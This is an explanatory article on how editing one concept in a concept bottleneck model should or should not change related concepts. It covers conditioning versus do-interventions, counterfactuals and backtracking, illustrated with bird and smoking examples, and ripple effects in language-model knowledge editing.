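# When editing one concept in a model should change related concepts

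## Concepts inside a model and what it means to edit one

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird species, by computing long lists of numbers that mean little to a person reading them. Researchers can build or adapt some networks so that a few of these numbers represent concepts, which are properties with ordinary names such as "yellow crown", "bone spur" or "smoker". A user can look up the value the network computed for a concept, replace it, and let the network finish its calculation from there. This replacement is an edit, which most papers call an intervention. Properties in the world rarely vary alone, so an edit to one concept raises the question of whether the concepts the user left untouched should change too.

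*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) describes a user correcting a network's reading of a photograph of a yellow warbler, a small bird with a fully yellow body. The network has got the concept "primary colour: yellow" wrong, so the user sets it to 1, and the probability of the label "yellow warbler" goes up. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues think the probability of "yellow crown" (the crown is the top of the head) should go up too, since that would make the correct label even more likely. In an ordinary network of this kind, the crown value does not change.

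Their answer is hard to dispute for the warbler, but a male American goldfinch in summer is also bright yellow and has a black cap. A network that always changed the two concepts together would describe the warbler more accurately and the goldfinch less accurately.

### From input to concepts, from concepts to label

The network in the example is a concept bottleneck model, or CBM. The idea of predicting named properties first and a label second is older, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave it the form that most later work starts from. It has two parts. A concept predictor g takes the input x and produces one value for each of k concepts. A label predictor f takes those k values and produces the label:

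ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ), so that ŷ = f(g(x)).

The hats mark predictions, as opposed to the true concepts c and the true label y. The term "bottleneck" refers to the fact that f receives information about the photograph only through the k concept values. If the designer adds a second route directly from input to label, a clean edit is no longer possible, because that route may carry information about the concept the user changed.

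Training a CBM requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the final answer. Koh and colleagues used knee x-rays and bird photographs. For the x-rays, the model predicts a grade of arthritis from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes the bird collection, which has 11,788 images of 200 species and 312 yes/no attributes in 28 groups. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of a body part, and belly colour alone has 15 options.

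Koh and colleagues kept 112 of these attributes and cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled black-winged. This makes the labels less noisy, but it also means that the links between concepts in this dataset come from the profiles of whole species, and a single unusual crow doesn't affect them.

For yes/no concepts, g does not produce a probability straight away. It produces a logit, a score that can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function turns a logit ℓ into a probability:

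σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)).

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The same change in logit can also have very different effects on the probability. Adding 1 to a logit of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while adding 1 to a logit of 4 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. Some methods for spreading an edit work on logits, so a shift that looks large in logits may be too small to notice in probabilities.

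### What a standard edit does

The standard edit overwrites some of the model's concept predictions. In the notation of *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023), the user picks a set S of concepts and supplies their true values. The network keeps its own predictions for every concept outside S, and f recomputes the label from the combined list without g running again.

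As an example with invented numbers, suppose that g gives "primary colour: yellow" a logit of −1.0 (a probability of 0.27) and "yellow crown" a logit of −0.4 (a probability of 0.40). Suppose also that f scores "yellow warbler" by putting 2 × (primary yellow) + 1.5 × (yellow crown) − 2 through the sigmoid.

| | Primary colour yellow | Yellow crown | Label "yellow warbler" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
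| Standard overwrite | 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Overwrite, with the crown raised as well | 1 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The middle row shows what a CBM does. The bottom row shows what Vandenhirtz and colleagues want, but the 0.90 here was set by hand, and finding the right value is the hard part.

Some CBMs pass logits to f, so the user cannot just overwrite a concept with "1", which is an ordinary value for a logit. Koh and colleagues instead use a procedure they call ad hoc. They set the logit to the 95th percentile of the concept's values over the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent.

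In the bird task, Koh and colleagues also group concepts that describe one underlying fact and edit them together. "Red wing" and "black wing" are separate concepts, for example, but a person who looks at the wing can answer for both at once. Editing by group removes the crudest contradictions, such as a bird whose primary colour is set to yellow while "brown" stays at 0.7. It does not update the crown concepts, which belong to another group.

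A user may overwrite a concept's value to correct an error or to test a hypothetical change. For example, a radiologist may see that the network scored an image artefact as a bone spur, and correct the value. Or the radiologist may know that the joint space is narrow but change that value to see whether the network would still predict severe arthritis. The arithmetic inside a CBM is identical in both cases.

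Koh and colleagues add that either kind of edit changes the value inside the model, not the knee itself. In their hypothetical example, swelling is strongly correlated with arthritis but does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a patient would not bring on the disease, but correcting a wrong swelling value in the model can still improve the predicted grade. They also say that an edit's usefulness depends on how well the predicted concepts match the real ones. If the value labelled "bone spur" tracks something else, setting it to 1 gives f no useful information about bone spurs.

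### Why the other concepts stay put

In mechanical terms the answer is short: the edit happens after g has finished, and no connection leads from one concept value to another. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, gives the same fact in terms of probability, which is more useful for seeing what one would have to change. A standard CBM treats the probability of a whole list of concepts as a product of separate terms:

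p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x) × … × p(cₖ | x).

The bar means "given". To find the probability of a yellow crown given the photograph and a yellow primary colour, we divide the probability that both are yellow by the probability that the primary colour is yellow. In the invented example that is (0.27 × 0.40) / 0.27, which is 0.40 again. The probability of the edited concept cancels, whatever its value. If a network instead assigned 0.24 to both being yellow, rather than the product 0.11, the result would be 0.24 / 0.27, or 0.89. So editing the primary colour can change the probability of a yellow crown only if the network represents the concepts jointly.

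The product assumes only that concepts are conditionally independent given the input. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists a "strict concept independence assumption" among the main weaknesses of CBMs and describes it as the assumption that concepts are mutually independent. The product does not require mutual independence. The predictions for yellow body and yellow crown may rise and fall together across a thousand photographs, because g computes both from the same image. But the product does assume that, for any one photograph, knowing whether the body is yellow gives no further information about whether the crown is.

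This might be nearly right if g extracted all the relevant information from the photograph. But users correct g where it has made a mistake, and a mistake about the body is a reason to doubt its prediction for the crown.

### Correlation and causal graphs

Correlation is the looser of two kinds of link between concepts that matter here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines A and B as independent if the probability of both equals the product of their individual probabilities, and as correlated otherwise.

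Park illustrates this with faces. Three of four people with earrings wear a necklace, but only one of four people without earrings does. Half of the eight wear earrings and half wear a necklace, so if the two were independent, we would expect two people to wear both, but three do. Neither item causes the other, but both are typical of someone who has dressed up. Once we know that a person has dressed up, knowing whether they wear earrings doesn't help predict whether they wear a necklace.

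Correlation is symmetric. Two concepts can be correlated because one causes the other, because they share a cause, or by accident of how the data was collected. A spurious correlation is one that holds in the training data but need not hold where people use the model.

A causal graph records something stricter. It is a diagram with one point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and it contains no loops. The variables with arrows into a variable are its parents. Its descendants are everything that one can reach from it by following arrows forwards. (The encyclopedia also counts a variable among its own descendants, for convenience; the everyday sense, which leaves it out, is easier to use when the question is what else should change.)

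The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. With the knob on high, the meat comes out well done. If someone forces the flame to low by outside means, the meat comes out rare because it is a descendant of the flame, but the knob and the gas level stay on high because they are upstream. An outside change affects only what lies downstream of it, whereas learning that the flame is low would also be evidence about the knob.

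Where the causal graph comes from and whether it is correct are separate questions. An arrow between age and grey hair is uncontroversial, but there may be no arrow between the colours of a bird's body and crown, because a shared cause, the species, seems to explain their relationship better.

### Editing a network that has no bottleneck

The hidden layers of most networks hold activations, lists of numbers that training has shaped only to produce good outputs. The individual numbers in a layer don't each stand for a concept, so researchers look for a concept by training a probe, a small model that takes the activations as input and predicts the concept. Belinkov (2021) describes this method and its main limit in *Probing Classifiers*. A probe's success shows that the activations carry information correlated with a property, but the network may not use that information. Koh and colleagues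 point out that even with an accurate probe, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only one concept changes.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn the probe into an editing tool in three steps. They train a probe q on a small set of examples with concept labels. Given the activations z for one input and the desired concept values c′, they search for new activations z′ that satisfy the probe and stay close to the old ones, by minimising

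λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′).

Here L measures how far the probe's readings are from the desired values, d is the distance between the new and old activations, and λ sets the weight of L relative to d. The rest of the network then computes the output from z′.

The list c′ has an entry for every concept that the probe reads. Someone who wants to edit only "yellow body" must still decide whether to keep the old value for "yellow crown" or revise it, which is the warbler question again. Concepts that the probe was never trained on have no entry, and only the formula's general preference for small movements limits how much they change.

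### Two opposite errors

Propagation is a change that an edit causes in a concept it did not directly target. An edit can go wrong by leaving a related concept at a value that no longer fits, or by changing a concept that should have stayed the same. The second error is called a collateral change.

*Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example of an edit that can go wrong in two ways. A user has a picture of a woman and asks what she would look like if she were older. Age affects hair colour, so some grey should probably appear. Age does not affect gender, but in the hypothetical training data the older people are mostly men and the younger ones mostly women, so an editing method that follows the correlations may return an older man. Holding gender constant prevents that error, but the method may still return an older woman whose hair has not turned grey.

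When a correction leaves related concepts unchanged, the user may have to correct them one at a time, as *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out. With 112 bird concepts, that is a lot of work. A hypothetical change that does the same creates a subtler problem, because f receives a combination such as a yellow bird with no yellow parts. That combination may resemble nothing in f's training data, and f's output for it may mean very little.

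Collateral change is harder to notice because a user who set one value has little reason to recheck the others. The model may have scored the goldfinch's black cap correctly until the edit to the body colour changed that score.

In a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM), editing one concept leaves the others unchanged. This prevents unwanted changes, but it also means that related concepts don't update when they should. Propagating the edit through every correlation updates related concepts but can also change ones that should stay the same. Which other concepts should change depends on what the user meant by the edit. A correction requires conditioning, which updates the other concepts in light of a newly learned fact. A hypothetical change usually requires the do-operator, which sets a concept's value from outside and leaves its causes unchanged.

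## Deciding what an edit says about the world

A model might read photographs of patients and compute values for the concepts "smoking", "yellow fingers" and "lung cancer". A user who changes "yellow fingers" from 0 to 1 could mean any of three things.

The edit may be a correction, if the user has looked at the patient's hands, or a hypothetical change, such as someone dyeing the fingers yellow. Or it may only be a test of the model's reasoning, for instance of whether its cancer prediction depends on the yellow-fingers value at all, with no claim about the patient.

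How a user makes an edit does not determine whether it is a correction or a hypothetical change. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) divides interventions into "confirmation", where a user overwrites a predicted concept, and "manipulation", where a user alters the input so that the model's prediction flips. Its example of manipulation is a skin image in which the model has missed some dots, so the user digitally enhances them. This is still a correction in the sense used here, because the dots are on the skin. Painting dots onto clear skin with the same software would be a hypothetical change.

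### A structural causal model of the patient

To work out what each kind of edit should do to the other concepts, we need a description of how the concepts produce one another. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define a structural causal model as a list of assignments, one per variable, together with a probability distribution over noise terms:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ).

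PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ in the causal graph. The noise term Uᵢ covers everything else that affects Xᵢ, including chance and unmeasured causes. The sign := means that the variable on the left takes the value of the right-hand side, so one can't rearrange the assignment to make a parent depend on its child.

In the patient example, smoking (S) causes both yellow fingers (Y) and lung cancer (L), and the causal graph has no other arrows. The numbers are invented. Each noise term is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others.

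- S := 1 if U_S is below 0.3.
- Y := 1 if U_Y is below 0.8 for a smoker, or below 0.1 for a non-smoker.
- L := 1 if U_L is below 0.2 for a smoker, or below 0.02 for a non-smoker.

So 30% of patients smoke, and the probability of lung cancer for a patient we know nothing about is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074.

### Seeing yellow fingers and dyeing them

Conditioning means keeping only the cases that fit what we have learned. Smokers with yellow fingers make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of all patients, and non-smokers with yellow fingers make up 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Among patients with yellow fingers, 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07) = 77% smoke. The probability of lung cancer in this group is 0.77 × 0.2 + 0.23 × 0.02 = 0.159, about twice the probability before conditioning.

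The do-operator replaces an assignment. To represent dyeing the fingers, we delete the line for Y and write Y := 1 in its place, which removes the arrow from smoking to yellow fingers. The lines for smoking and lung cancer stay as they were, so the probability of cancer stays at 0.074. In symbols,

P(L | Y = 1) = 0.159, but P(L | do(Y = 1)) = 0.074.

Researchers who study causation have long known about this difference, and *A Cubical Formalisation of Topos Causal Models* (Sargsyan, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of it for an extreme case. A hidden cause, present with probability p, switches on both X and an outcome, and X has no effect on the outcome. Seeing X = 1 makes the outcome certain, while setting X to 1 leaves its probability at p. Sargsyan also shows that the same event, "X = x", describes both an observation and an intervention. So a program that receives only "yellow fingers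 = 1" from its user lacks the information to choose between 0.159 and 0.074.

### Adding the photograph

A concept model's input is also evidence. Suppose the photograph shows the patient's face but not their hands, and lowers the probability of smoking from 0.30 to 0.05. Suppose also that it is evidence about fingers and cancer only through smoking. The probability of lung cancer is then 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.029.

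Now the user looks at the patient's hands and corrects "yellow fingers" to 1. The weight for a smoker with yellow fingers is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and for a non-smoker it is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The probability of smoking rises to 0.04 / 0.135 = 0.30, and that of lung cancer to 0.073. If the user had asked about dye instead, both probabilities would have stayed at their values from the photograph.

| | Smoking | Lung cancer |
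|---|---|---|
| No photograph, before the edit | 0.30 | 0.074 |
| No photograph, fingers seen to be yellow | 0.77 | 0.159 |
| No photograph, fingers dyed yellow | 0.30 | 0.074 |
| Photograph, before the edit | 0.05 | 0.029 |
| Photograph, fingers seen to be yellow | 0.30 | 0.073 |
| Photograph, fingers dyed yellow | 0.05 | 0.029 |

The right answer to the correction is 0.073. A model that left cancer at 0.029 would be ignoring the correction, and one that moved it to 0.159 would be ignoring the photograph. The target for a correction is therefore the probability of each untouched concept given both the input and the corrected value:

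P(untouched concepts | x, corrected concepts at their true values).

### Which concepts each edit may change

The correction to yellow fingers changed smoking, a cause of yellow fingers, and lung cancer, a sibling (another effect of the same cause). A correction to smoking would change its effects, raising yellow fingers to 0.8 and lung cancer to 0.2. So a correction may rightly change causes, effects and siblings, but it does not have to. For example, if the user has already confirmed that the patient smokes, yellow fingers add no information about cancer, which stays at 0.2.

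As with the gas grill, hypothetically changing a variable with the do-operator can affect only its descendants, because replacing the assignment for one variable alters only the calculations that use it, directly or through a chain of others. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) calls this "forward-tracking". Yellow fingers have no descendants in the example, so dyeing them changes nothing else.

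Learning that a patient smokes and making a patient smoke give the same result, because nothing in the graph causes smoking. Both put yellow fingers at 0.8 and lung cancer at 0.2.

They can come apart when an edited concept and its descendant share a cause. Add a fourth concept, whether the doctor asks the patient about smoking (Q). Yellow fingers prompt the question, and so does the smell of smoke, so Q has arrows from both Y and S. Suppose that the doctor asks 90% of smokers with yellow fingers and 50% of non-smokers with yellow fingers. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the general formulas for a graph of this shape:

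P(Q | do(Y = 1)) = Σ P(s) × P(Q | s, Y = 1)

P(Q | Y = 1) = Σ P(s | Y = 1) × P(Q | s, Y = 1),

where each sum runs over smokers and non-smokers. Dyeing the fingers gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. Seeing that they are yellow gives 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.81. A user who knows only that Q is a descendant of Y knows that it may change, but the size of the right change still depends on what the edit means.

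### Counterfactuals about one patient

A hypothetical change often concerns a particular person we already know something about. This makes it a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened to that person. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe the standard three-step procedure for evaluating such claims.

1. Abduction: use the known facts to update the probabilities of the noise terms.
2. Action: replace the assignment for the edited concept, as the do-operator does.
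3. Prediction: run the altered model with the updated noise terms.

Suppose a patient smokes and has lung cancer, and we ask how likely they would be to have cancer if they had never smoked. In the abduction step, we infer from the patient's smoking and cancer that U_L lies between 0 and 0.2. In the action step, we set S := 0. In the prediction step, a non-smoker gets cancer if U_L is below 0.02, which is a tenth of the remaining range, so the probability is 0.1. For a random patient prevented from smoking, the probability is only 0.02. It is higher for this patient because their cancer is a sign that they are unusually susceptible.

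The 0.1 depends on using the same noise term for smokers and non-smokers. If each group had its own independent noise term, the graph and all the probabilities so far would be the same, but the answer would be 0.02. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that counterfactuals of this kind require full knowledge of the functions, which is hard to obtain. A causal graph with a table of probabilities is enough to work out what dyeing or smoking does on average, but not always what would have happened to one person.

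Counterfactuals also limit the earlier finding that a correction and a hypothetical change to smoking have the same effects. That finding holds with no input, or with a photograph that is evidence about cancer only through smoking. Suppose the input is a chest x-ray with a shadow, which appears in 90% of patients with lung cancer and 10% of those without. If the user corrects smoking to 1, the probability of cancer is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69. If the user asks whether this patient would have cancer had someone made them smoke, the three steps give 0.50. The second probability is lower because about half of patients with such a shadow do not smoke, and in a non-smoker the shadow is usually a false alarm, so it is weaker evidence of what smoking would have done.

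### Testing the model's own reasoning

A test of the model's reasoning has a different standard of success. Koh and colleagues want to know how changing a concept value affects the model's prediction, and they give the example "if the model did not think the joint space was too narrow". This condition is about the model, so a claim with this condition can be true even if the model is completely wrong about knees.

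*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for a model that learns a graph of links between its concepts. The paper describes a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking. Such a model may predict well, even though smoking actually causes lung cancer. In one test on photographs of faces, setting "wearing lipstick" to 1 made the model change "heavy makeup" and "attractive" to 1 as well. Putting on lipstick doesn't give a face heavy makeup, but the change correctly shows how this model links its concepts, which is useful to anyone looking for bias.

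In such a test, a change in an unedited concept is information about the model, so there is no reason to suppress it. The user does need to choose whether to measure the direct effect of one value on the label, by holding the other concepts fixed, or its total effect through the model, by letting them change.

### Is a correction a do-intervention?

Researchers disagree on how to classify corrections. Koh and colleagues take the most modest position, saying that they edit the predicted value and not the concept in reality. This has the advantage of requiring no causal graph or account of how concepts vary together. But leaving the other concepts unchanged still implies an assumption about them. In the smoking example, the model keeps lung cancer at 0.029 after the correction, as if yellow fingers provided no information about lung cancer beyond what was already in the photograph.

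*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model that predicts each concept from its causes, says in a footnote that corrections are "a special case" of do-interventions in which the value someone sets is the true one. The paper does not argue for this at length, but there is a good argument for it. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen list a standard assumption called consistency, under which a person who received a treatment has the outcome that the treatment would have produced in them. By the same reasoning, forcing a patient's fingers to be yellow when they are already yellow changes nothing, so a do-intervention with the true value seems to describe the actual world correctly.

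The argument is right about the world but leaves out what the user has learned about it. Write L′ for whether a patient would have cancer if someone set their fingers to yellow. For patients whose fingers are already yellow, L′ equals L, so

P(L | Y = 1) = P(L′ | Y = 1) = 0.159, while P(L | do(Y = 1)) = P(L′) = 0.074.

Consistency justifies replacing L with L′ but not dropping the condition Y = 1, which is exactly what we learned from the correction. We can keep the language of interventions by putting the corrected value into the abduction step, but then only the abduction step changes anything.

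De Felice and colleagues also have a practical reason for their choice. In their model an edit affects only causally downstream concepts, so it cannot change a concept because of a spurious correlation, which is an advantage when the training data are misleading. But a link can be non-causal without being spurious. Yellow fingers don't cause cancer, but they are evidence of it wherever smoking stains fingers and causes cancer. The do-operator discards that evidence along with the spurious correlations.

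Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, also express expert corrections with the do-operator, in a model that combines a neural network with a causal graph. They say that knowing a patient smokes should raise the likelihood of lung cancer. Because smoking is a cause, conditioning and the do-operator give the same answer in the graph alone. Their target is the distribution given both the input and the intervention, which is an advantage over a purely population-level calculation.

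Their formula gives a different result for a correction to an effect. In the simple case where the photograph depends only on the concepts, Chen and Zhao obtain the target by multiplying the model's joint prediction for the concepts by this ratio and then rescaling:

P(concepts after the do-operation) / P(concepts).

For yellow fingers, the ratio is 1 / 0.8 for smokers and 1 / 0.1 for non-smokers. Multiplying the weights from the photograph, 0.04 and 0.095, by these ratios gives 0.05 and 0.95. This cancels the fingers' evidence about smoking and returns the probability of cancer to 0.029. That is correct if the fingers were dyed, but a doctor who had just seen the patient's hands would want 0.073.

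The experiments by De Felice and colleagues and by Chen and Zhao don't settle the dispute, because both teams correct concepts from the top of the causal graph downwards. A concept at the top has no causes in the graph, so correcting it can't update any belief about causes. By the time the researchers correct a concept further down, they have often already corrected its causes. The two readings differ most when a user corrects an effect while its causes are still uncertain, for example when a doctor can see a patient's fingers but doesn't know their habits.

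Dominici and colleagues treat corrections and do-interventions as separate operations. In their model, a do-intervention cuts the edited concept off from its causes and can override an earlier correction. But a correction still spreads only to descendants, so correcting "yellow fingers" would not change "smoking".

The stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead conditions on the corrected concepts, as Chen and Zhao note. Conditioning is arguably the best interpretation of a correction, since a user who reports a fact has given evidence about the patient without acting on them. But it requires a reliable estimate of how the concepts vary together. If the model learned that estimate from unrepresentative data, conditioning will spread its errors to the corrected concept's causes, effects and siblings. A designer with such data may reasonably use the do-operator for corrections,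 accepting that some concepts will stay out of date.

### When a hypothetical change should reach the causes

The do-operator is only one way to interpret a hypothetical change. "If her fingers had not been yellow" may mean that she had scrubbed them, or that she had never smoked. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trace this ambiguity to the two ways a fact could have been different in a deterministic model, where the assignments and noise terms together fix everything that happens. Either an assignment failed, or the noise terms had other values. The do-operator overrides an assignment, while a backtracking counterfactual keeps every assignment and changes the noise terms, preferably by as little as possible, so the causes of the edited concept may change too.

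Their clearest example is a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. The question is what would have happened if the first rifleman had not shot. On the do-operator's reading, he disobeyed or his rifle jammed, so the second rifleman still shot and the prisoner is still dead. On the backtracking reading, both riflemen always follow the signal, so there was no signal and no court order, and the prisoner is alive.

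Backtracking often has more than one solution. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show this with three variables,

X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y, Z := X + Y + U_Z,

and the observation X = 1, Y = 2, Z = 2. This fixes the noise terms at 1, 1 and −1. If Y had been 3, the do-operator leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 3. With backtracking, the extra unit in Y has to come from somewhere. If it comes from U_Y, then X = 1 and Z = 3, as before. If it comes from X, then X = 2 and Z = 4. If each supplies half, then X = 1.5 and Z = 3.5. To choose, or to take a weighted average, the user must say how readily each noise term could have been different. Von Kügelgen and colleagues express this as a probability distribution over alternative noise values, given the actual ones.

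Under one simple distribution, attributed to Lucas and Kemp (2015), each noise term keeps its actual value with probability s and otherwise takes a new random value. For a patient who smokes and has yellow fingers and lung cancer, we can use this distribution to calculate what would be true if the fingers had not been yellow. With s = 0.8, there is a 78% chance that the patient would not have smoked and a 25% chance of lung cancer. With s = 0, the calculation ignores the actual patient, and the chance of cancer is 3.6%, the ordinary conditional probability for someone without yellow fingers. The do-operator, by contrast, leaves the patient a smoker with lung cancer.

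Backtracking therefore affects the same kinds of concepts as a correction, namely causes, effects and siblings. But while a correction adds a true fact about the patient, backtracking supposes something false and keeps as much of the rest unchanged as the chosen distribution allows.

People use both readings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments by Gerstenberg and colleagues (2013) in which participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event, while most did not backtrack when asked about its effects. They recommend a similar division for explaining a model's decisions. If a bank tells an applicant that earning $5,000 more would secure a loan, the explanation should follow the effects of that change, for instance on savings, so the do-operator is appropriate. If the applicant wants to understand or contest the decision, the researchers think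 backtracking deserves attention, partly because it keeps the imagined case closer to cases that actually occur.

Backtracking is a poor way to find out what causes what. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that models with different causal graphs can give identical backtracking answers. In an example from *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), two people throw rocks at a bottle, and only the first person's rock hits and shatters it. If the closest alternative in which the second person doesn't throw is one in which neither throws, then the bottle would have survived, and the second throw is wrongly counted as a cause of the breakage. A user who wants to know what a concept does should hold its causes fixed, but has to let them change to find out what kind of patient would have had clean fingers.

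## Listing what should change and what should stay

Once a user knows whether an edit is a correction or a hypothetical change, they can list which of the concepts they didn't edit must change, which may change and which must stay the same. It is better to make this list before running the edit, because afterwards it is easy to justify whatever the model did. Users don't need the list if they are testing the model's own reasoning.

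### Four kinds of link

Where a concept belongs on the list depends mainly on what links it to the edited concept.

Some links hold by definition. If every bird has exactly one primary colour, then setting "primary colour: yellow" to 1 means that every other primary colour must go to 0. Definitions also link categories to subcategories. Every warbler is a bird, so setting "warbler" to 1 forces "bird" to 1, but setting "bird" to 1 leaves "warbler" open. A definition can also limit the new values without fully determining them. Suppose a model gives yellow 0.27, brown 0.60 and black 0.13, and the user sets yellow to 0. Brown and black must now add up to 1. Rescaling them gives 0.82 and 0.18, but the definition would allow other splits. Definitions hold for both corrections and hypothetical changes, because even a dyed bird can't have both yellow and brown as its only primary colour.

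When one concept causes another, correcting either one may change the other, but a hypothetical change should carry over only from the cause to the effect. Most effects belong under "may change", because few causes guarantee their effects. In the earlier example, one smoker in five doesn't have yellow fingers.

Two concepts can share a cause, as the colours of a bird's body and crown do. Correcting one may then change the other, but painting the body must not change the crown's colour.

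Other correlations are accidents of the dataset, like the one between being older and being male in Pan and Bareinboim's example. Neither a correction nor a hypothetical change to one concept should change the other because of such a correlation. But whether a correlation is an accident depends on where people will use the model. At a clinic whose older patients really are mostly men, age is some evidence of gender, so a correction to age may also change gender, though a hypothetical change to age still should not.

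### A list for one patient

In the smoking example, a user sets "yellow fingers" to 1. Suppose the model also has the concepts "discoloured fingers", "fingers of normal colour" and "glasses", and the smokers in the training data happened to wear glasses more often than the non-smokers.

| Untouched concept | Link to yellow fingers | The user has seen yellow fingers | Someone dyes the fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
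| Discoloured fingers | Definition (wider category) | Must change to 1 | Must change to 1 |
| Fingers of normal colour | Definition (exclusive) | Must change to 0 | Must change to 0 |
| Smoking | Cause | May rise | Must stay |
| Lung cancer | Shared cause | May rise | Must stay |
| Doctor asks about smoking | Effect | May rise | May rise |
| Glasses | Accident of the dataset | Must stay | Must stay |

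A concept's group can depend on what the user already knows. Once the user has confirmed that the patient smokes, smoking and lung cancer both move to "must stay", while the doctor's question remains under "may rise".

"May rise" is a weak entry because a model can satisfy it by leaving the probability of lung cancer unchanged or by raising it far too much. With a full causal model of the patient, the user can write a number instead. In the earlier case with a photograph, the probability of cancer should go from 0.029 to 0.073. Without a full causal model, a direction and a reason are still worth writing down.

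### Ripple effects in language models

The best-developed lists of what should change and what should stay come from research on language models, where "knowledge editing" means changing a fact that a model has learned, usually by adjusting some of its weights. Unlike an edit to a concept bottleneck model, which affects one input, a change to the weights affects the model's answers from then on. Researchers write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lionel Messi", "plays for" and "Inter Miami".

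Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argue that tests of an edit should check related facts as well as the new answer and unrelated facts. They define the ripple effect of an edit as the further facts that the model needs to add, change or delete to reflect the world after the edit. When Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the league he plays in changes, and his country of residence might change too. Moving Rome from Italy to France would affect many more facts, including the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome.

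Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, contains several thousand edits, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit on average. The questions fall under six criteria, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. An appendix to *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the criteria into four that require new knowledge and two that require the old knowledge to stay.

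| Criterion | Example after the edit | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe | Change |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Change |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe | Change |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" | Change |
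| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Stability |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person as before | Stability |

To decide what should change, Cohen and colleagues took 54 relations and listed by hand which other relations depend on each. For "mother", the dependent relations include "sibling", "aunt" and "uncle". They then wrote a rule for working out each new answer. Any of the 54 relations not on the list for an edit can be used to test relation specificity. Each relation is therefore treated as either dependent or independent, with no group for facts that may change.

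This works well for definitions but less well for looser links. A footballer who joins a club in Miami will probably move to the United States, but he doesn't have to. Qin and colleagues expect a model taught that Leonardo DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen to conclude that he mainly speaks Arabic. That would be a reasonable guess about someone who grew up in Syria, but a poor one about an American actor who changed citizenship.

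They also found models that answered "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. The answer had changed, as they wanted, but Syria isn't a language. Cohen and colleagues saw something similar when they examined failed answers. In at least 68% of them, the model no longer gave the old answer but gave a wrong one or said something like "unknown". An entry under "must change" therefore needs the new value as well.

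### Variable and preserved neighbours

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) list related facts before an edit and use the list to make the edit. They divide these facts into "variable" neighbours, which should change with the edit, and "preserved" neighbours, which should not. If the President of the United States changes from Biden to Trump, the First Lady changes from Jill Biden to Melania Trump, while the capital and the currency stay the same. A variable neighbour must follow from the edit, not merely be associated with it.

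The method then searches for one change to the weights that gives the variable neighbours their new values and disturbs the preserved ones as little as possible. Huang and colleagues found that removing the part that protects preserved neighbours lowered the two stability scores by 16 and 19 percentage points, while removing the part that coordinates the variable neighbours lowered the three propagation scores by about 11 points each.

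Software writes these lists, using logical rules and a language model, so they contain mistakes. In a check of 200 RippleEdits edits, another language model accepted 95% of the variable neighbours and 97% of the preserved ones. That model could also label a neighbour "ambiguous", which is the closest label to "may change", but the editing method has no such group. Mistakes in the lists lower the scores. When the researchers replaced 30% of the neighbours with ones from other edits, the score for logical generalisation fell from 72.1% to 64.8%, and the score for preservation from 63.8% to 53.5%.

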